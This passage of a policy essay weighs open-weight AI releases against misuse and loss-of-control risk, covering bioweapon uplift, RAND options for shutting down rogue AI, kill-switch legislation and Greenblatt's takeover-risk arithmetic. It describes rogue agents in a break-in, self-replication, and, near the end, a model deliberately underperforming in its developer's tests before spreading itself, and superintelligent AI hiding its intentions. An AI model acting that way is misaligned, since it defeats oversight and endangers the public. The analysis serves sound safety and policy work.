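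Computing power speeds up only part of the response to a pathogen. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. Nearly all of those eleven months went on trials, manufacturing and review, while the virus spread. Better AI could shorten some of these steps, but it would have saved at most about two days on the design.

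An attacker needs very little computing power to get a model's advice on a laboratory procedure, so the labs' enormous advantage in chips does not help defend against this. Dickson cites 2025 tests in which leading models outperformed virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work. Answering such questions is far from making a weapon, but the answers give a novice knowledge they would otherwise lack.

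The better defences against pathogens therefore don't depend on one model outperforming another. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check what their customers are ordering. Such checks would also hinder a rogue AI system, which would need a laboratory and people to work in it. But they work because someone controls the materials, and an AI lab's technical lead adds little to that control. Where the checks fail, Kokotajlo's alternative is to find the plotters before they act, and Dickson's objection to worldwide surveillance fully applies to that.

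Alexander is less worried, mainly because of history and politics. He writes that most bioterrorists are very bad at it, and that the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, and he expects governments to react to the first small successful attack. The strongest objection, which he raises himself, is that attacks are so rare and AI is improving so fast that nobody may attempt one between those two stages.

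The objection depends heavily on the speed of AI progress. Going from twice to a thousand times as deadly takes about nine doublings. If attempts occur once a year on average and the effect of AI doubles every six months, the interval lasts four and a half years, with about a 99 per cent chance of at least one attempt. If the effect doubles every month, the interval lasts nine months and the chance is about 53 per cent. These rates are invented, but they show why faster progress, which makes Kokotajlo more confident in defence, should make Alexander less confident of a warning. Alexander answers that AI would also make attacks more frequent, and that hacking alone would alarm governments enough. The second point is stronger, although the July break-in did not alarm them enough.

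The discussion above concerns misuse, where most of the evidence is. It is relevant to loss of control because a rogue system could try to use the same weapons, and defenders would face the same physical delays.

### Finding and shutting down rogue AI systems

Very little research deals with what to do once a rogue AI system has spread around the world. The most direct treatment is *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), from the research organisation RAND. It identifies three options that the United States could use alone, at short notice and with global effect, if such a system were about to cause a catastrophe.

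One way to fight an uncontrolled AI is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong enough pulse would take around 150 explosions. Large data centres' buildings might protect the computers inside. The damage to power grids would also hurt the people trying to fight the AI, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

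Shutting down the internet would slow a rogue system's spread and make it harder for copies to coordinate. But the internet has redundant connections and no single off switch, so a shutdown would probably be incomplete. It would also cut off essential services, and it wouldn't stop copies already running on machines that can work offline.

The remaining option is to use specialised AI against the rogue one, including what Vermeer calls "hunter/killer AI". This is the most literal case of controlled models defending against uncontrolled ones. It would cause less collateral damage than the other two options, but Vermeer considers it speculative, doubts that it would work against a sophisticated opponent, and warns that people could lose control of the specialised AI as well.

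Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, that governments need to plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing such a situation matters most. The paper covers only the extreme case and deliberately leaves out more local measures, such as isolating parts of a network or cutting power to a data centre, though Vermeer expects them to be an important part of any response. Those measures are far more relevant than nuclear weapons for the agents of 2026, which need scarce hardware and have not survived a determined effort to remove them.

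Responders would also have to identify who or what was behind an attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that this emerged as a key need in an exercise where participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Hugging Face had the same problem when it announced the break-in on 16 July. It could not tell whether the agents were using an open-weight model or a closed one that someone had tricked into misbehaving. Five days later, OpenAI confirmed that the agents were running on its own models.

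*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, another RAND report (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), recommends that governments strengthen the protection of model weights. That would make it harder for a closed model to escape or be stolen, but it wouldn't help with weights that anyone can already download.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US Congress introduced on 23 July, would require large developers to be technically able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. This is a sensible precaution for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, and OpenAI has since built something like it for its own research. But a developer could not carry out such an order for copies of a published model. Even if investigators identified the model within hours, they would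 still have to find every machine running it, then persuade each owner, cloud company or internet provider to cut it off.

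## Whether open models also reduce the risk inside labs

Open-weight models may reduce the risk that labs lose control of AI. Researchers outside the labs need models they can take apart and retrain, and what they learn may make the labs' own models safer. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made the most explicit version of this argument in June 2025 and quantified the downside.

### Greenblatt's argument

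When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction, especially biological ones. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated that if anyone could download a model with that ability, about 100,000 more people would die each year in expectation than if only well-guarded closed models had it. This is an average, since in most years few or no people would die, but occasionally a pandemic would kill millions.

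At $1 million to $10 million per life, the deaths would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of publishing weights were that large. He still concluded that the benefits probably outweigh the cost, because he put the chance of an AI takeover, the most extreme form of loss of control, at roughly 30 per cent. Open models could reduce that chance by helping outsiders do safety research and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. He did not try to measure either effect.

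He does not advocate releasing such models, which he describes as paying "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain reduction in a later risk. He thinks a company that released one would be acting unilaterally and aggressively unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a citizens' assembly, had made the decision. But he advises people whose main concern is loss of control not to campaign against release at this level, because they would be starting a damaging fight over something that is probably good by their own standards. He would prefer that they press companies to keep their safety commitments, test their models honestly and filter virology out of the training data, which he guessed might cut the risk to a half or a third.

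### How small a change in takeover risk would matter

Greenblatt's pandemic figures do not quite add up to his total of 100,000 extra deaths a year. He put deaths from Covid-19 at around 30 million and thought open models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of exactly 0.1 percentage points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would take an increase of about 0.33 points, or an average of 100 million deaths per pandemic. He may have assumed some of both, since he stressed that much of the risk comes from rare but extreme outcomes. A reader of the post estimated that epidemics killed an average of 0.0287 per cent of the world's population each year from 1900 to 2023, which would be 2.36 million people a year today. Another 100,000 deaths would raise that by about 4 per cent.

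Greenblatt also gave a figure of perhaps 20 per cent for expected fatalities from takeover and other causes. If takeover accounted for all of them, it would kill two thirds of humanity on average (0.2 ÷ 0.3), or about 5.5 billion of the 8.23 billion people alive in 2025. The fall in takeover risk that would offset the pandemic deaths is then

(100,000 × years of extra pandemic risk) ÷ deaths in a takeover

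The table also shows the result if a takeover killed only a tenth of humanity.

| Years of extra pandemic risk | Takeover kills 5.5 billion | Takeover kills 823 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0018 percentage points | 0.012 percentage points |
| 5 | 0.009 percentage points | 0.06 percentage points |

A fall in takeover risk from 30 per cent to 29.9982 per cent, or about one part in 16,500, would offset the 100,000 pandemic deaths expected in one year. This is why Greenblatt can accept that many deaths. But if publishing the weights raised takeover risk by the same 0.0018 percentage points, it would add another 100,000 expected deaths. Nobody could detect a change that small in either direction.

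For anyone who thinks takeover is a serious possibility, whether release is worthwhile depends almost entirely on whether open models make takeover more or less likely, so the calculation does not show that release is worthwhile. The pandemic estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten without making much difference.

### What safety researchers need from open weights

With a model's weights, researchers can examine its internal activity, retrain it however they like and run it without refusals. Much of the evidence on open models comes from such research, including Palisade's replication tests. There would be less need for some of it, such as studies of tampering with published weights, if nobody published weights. But research on how models deceive, or on how training on a narrow task makes them misbehave more generally, is also useful to labs.

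It is less clear that this research needs the strongest open models. One reader objected to Greenblatt that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest models of early 2025 and mostly worked with models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. Someone else replied that some researchers used 70-billion-parameter models and would probably move to larger ones. If small models are enough for most purposes, developers could publish those and hold back the largest, which would preserve most of the research benefit and delay the danger. But small models may not reproduce the behaviour that matters most. The July agents developed some of their habits during large-scale reinforcement learning, and METR learned about them from OpenAI's own records, which an open-weight release would not have included.

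Labs could also give outsiders better access to closed models. *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) proposed giving researchers the minimum access they need through a controlled interface. Progress has been slow. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators often see only a model's answers and get days rather than weeks to test it. Apollo Research and the UK's AISI, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Labs could offer substitutes for most uses of open weights, but each substitute has a limit.

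| What researchers want to do | What a lab could offer | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Study a model's internal activity | An interface that reports it | Methods that the interface does not support |
| Retrain a model, for instance to make it misbehave | A hosted fine-tuning service | Experiments that the lab forbids |
| Measure abilities without refusals | A version without safeguards | Access for people the lab does not trust |
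| Repeat an old experiment | Continued access to old models | Any guarantee that the lab will not withdraw them |

More access brings risks for labs, such as leaks of trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues think technical controls and confidentiality agreements could handle most of these risks, although some privacy tools are still too cumbersome for large-scale use.

Outsiders' access may be getting worse. In *Model access for third-parties*, Nardo (2026) expected a growing gap between the models available to lab employees and those available to outside safety researchers, mainly because labs may never release their best models. Nardo had not heard researchers complain that safeguards were blocking their work, but commenters soon reported such problems. One wrote that cyber safeguards had become a huge problem for research on AI control. Apollo Research had no version of Anthropic's Fable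 without its restrictions on AI research, whereas OpenAI had given METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails for an evaluation before release. Researchers don't have to negotiate with a lab for this kind of access when a model is open, and they can use it for work that the lab would dislike.

Greenblatt accepts that better access to closed models would make the benefits of open weights "substantially lower". Dario Amodei is more sceptical. In Anthropic's July statement, he disputed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite at least as likely. His company keeps its weights closed, so he has an interest in that view, but some evidence supports it. The best published defences against tampering still fail after modest retraining, even though researchers have had open models to work with for years.

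Open models are harder to credit with raising public awareness, since two of the year's clearest warnings, the July break-in and Mythos Preview's hacking ability, came from closed models. After the break-in, Hugging Face did use an open model, GLM-5.2, to reconstruct what OpenAI's agents had done. This directly limited the damage from a lab's loss of control, although a closed model without the guardrails could have done the same.

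### Faster research and stronger competition

The freedom to retrain a model also helps people who want to make AI more capable. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) describes PostTrainBench, which tests how well AI systems can improve an open-weight model. Locus, a system from the startup Intology, scored 44.7 per cent using Anthropic's closed model Opus 5, compared with 34.1 per cent for Opus 5 without Intology's software. Given much more computing power, Locus trained models that together outperformed Alibaba's official instruction-tuned version of a small Qwen model. Labs can practise on their own models, so published weights mainly help outsiders learn to automate AI research.

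Greenblatt thinks this spread of capability research is probably harmful. An older forum post, *Sometimes people say releasing model weights is bad*, doubts that past releases by Meta and others brought advanced AI any closer, because the weights revealed no particularly interesting insight into architecture or training. That is a fair point about models built with familiar methods, but a developer that had found a better method might reveal some of it by releasing weights, since others can inspect the architecture and perhaps infer something about the training data. Greenblatt thought this was rarely a deciding factor, because most AI companies leak their methods anyway.

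Competition from open models could lower or raise the risk inside labs. Cheap open models might take customers from the leading labs and leave them less to invest, which Greenblatt mentions as a speculative benefit. They might also make the labs hurry. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, about 12 per cent of the 93-day lead that closed models had over the best open one in early December. The labs also compete with one another, so they would feel some of this pressure even without open models.

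None of these effects has a reliable estimate, and the break-even figure is so small that even a slight effect could change the conclusion. The gain to safety research from one more release at the frontier of open models looks modest, because researchers can do much of their work with smaller models and could do more with better access to closed ones. The harm from spreading capability research may also be modest, but it will probably grow as the models get better at AI research.

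### Where Greenblatt would draw the line

Greenblatt expected open weights to become harmful on balance once models could significantly accelerate AI research, perhaps making algorithmic progress (getting better results from the same computing power) 1.5 times faster. He expected the same once models could replicate and adapt autonomously. He was less sure about models that could speed up bioweapons research, but thought releasing their weights would probably be bad too.

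Open models have since moved well beyond Claude Opus 4 in general capability. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 roughly matched a closed model released seven months after Opus 4. Whether the strongest open models can also help amateurs make bioweapons depends partly on how their developers filtered the training data. But the choice Greenblatt discussed in 2025 is probably no longer available, and his higher thresholds now matter more.

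Open models have copied themselves between machines in laboratory tests but have not been shown to survive attempts to remove them. That is uncomfortably close to his threshold but probably short of it, since adaptation presumably includes finding new resources and coping with defenders.

No published test measures open models against the 1.5 figure. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development in August 2026 allows a very rough guess. If that share took no human time, and human time were the only constraint, the remaining 74 per cent would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or lower, because experiments wait for computing power. Open models that trail by two to eight months would reach the same ability between October 2026 and April 2027.

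Forecasts that Nardo took from the AI Futures model imply that open models would pass the threshold later, some time in 2028. In these forecasts, the speed-up in software research is 2.8 times in June 2028, and about 1.5 times for someone using models six months older. Progress in the second half of 2026 has been fast enough that the earlier date should be taken seriously, although outsiders with few chips would gain less from a model past the threshold than a lab would.

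Greenblatt thought it somewhat unlikely that large companies or governments would want to keep publishing models once they were this capable. He therefore advised people working on AI governance not to worry much about preventing deliberate releases, though he noted that companies might have commercial reasons to publish at any level of capability. His view now looks too optimistic, because Chinese developers have kept publishing their strongest models even as evidence on replication has accumulated, and their government has allowed it, though it could stop them.

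### Concentration of power

Many supporters of open models worry less about AI taking over than about who controls it. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but calls the instinct to centralise access "one of the least examined assumptions in the AI debate". Centralised access would let a handful of companies decide who can work at the frontier and which research is allowed. The essay in AI Frontiers calls the likely result "digital feudalism". Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds the risk that a few dominant companies would capture their regulators and keep competitors out.

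Using obedient AI to seize power would be misuse, not loss of control. Concentration of AI development matters for loss of control because a lab without serious rivals or outside examiners could more easily overlook or conceal a misaligned model. The July open letter that Microsoft published warns that a few dominant closed models would also be single points of failure. But popular open models are single points of failure too, as Tse and colleagues recognise, and they are harder to fix.

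Open weights spread the use of AI more widely than the ability to build it. By August 2025, according to AI Frontiers, developers had shared more than 330,000 modified versions of models from three companies, Mistral, Meta and Alibaba. People who adapt these models still depend on companies with a great deal of computing power to train new ones, and Meta has shown that such a company can change its mind about releasing them. But nobody can take away a model that a hospital or ministry has downloaded. Anthropic's customers had no such protection in June 2026, when an American export order led the company to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone.

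This is a strong argument for having good open models, but it does not require every frontier model to be open. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) proposes choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each stage, starting with monitored access or hosted fine-tuning where necessary. Before releasing Inkling, one of its own open-weight models, the company had Apollo Research test it for scheming and sabotage, which few open-weight developers have reported doing. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models, a standard that becomes easier to meet as more capable models are released openly.

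### Staying neutral until something goes wrong

Scott Alexander gives much the same political advice as Greenblatt, but without claiming that open models reduce takeover risk. He writes on Astral Codex Ten that he doubts open weights can last, but would rather wait to see what happens than spend effort on a ban. He would save early action for dangers where waiting for a first, smaller disaster would be too late. He counts superintelligent AI among these dangers, because it would hide its intentions until it was ready to strike, but not criminals hacking with open models.

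Supporters of open weights are numerous and convinced they are right, so Alexander expects fighting them now would fail and do great political damage. He wants safety advocates to state their prediction honestly and take no action. They could still support good policies that happen to hurt open models, if they admitted the harm. He also thinks supporters of open weights deserve a chance to prove him wrong, because open weights might decide whether people enter an age of advanced AI as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs".

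Greenblatt's advice to stay neutral applies only to campaigns, lobbying and similar activities. He doesn't object to people saying that a release is unacceptably dangerous. One of his readers thought some people should say so in advance, so that they have credibility after things go wrong.

Waiting is risky because the first serious incident may be a catastrophe. If open models raise the chance of a Covid-sized pandemic by 0.33 percentage points a year, as Greenblatt's total implies, there is about a 97 per cent chance that they would not cause one in ten years, and many people would conclude that the danger had been exaggerated. But the first such pandemic would kill 30 million people. Alexander expects small, clumsy attacks to provoke a ban long before that. They might, but Amodei points out in Anthropic's statement that defending against a pandemic virus takes years even in the best case,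 so a ban would have to come well before the serious attack.

Alexander's own reason for acting early against superintelligent AI also applies to loss of control from open weights. In what another of Greenblatt's readers considered the main route from open release to extinction, a dangerous model deliberately underperforms in its developer's tests, the developer publishes it, and it begins to copy itself. The first clear sign of trouble might be an agent already running on many machines. Mandatory testing before release, which people can support without supporting a ban, would prevent this only if the testers could tell that the model was holding back.
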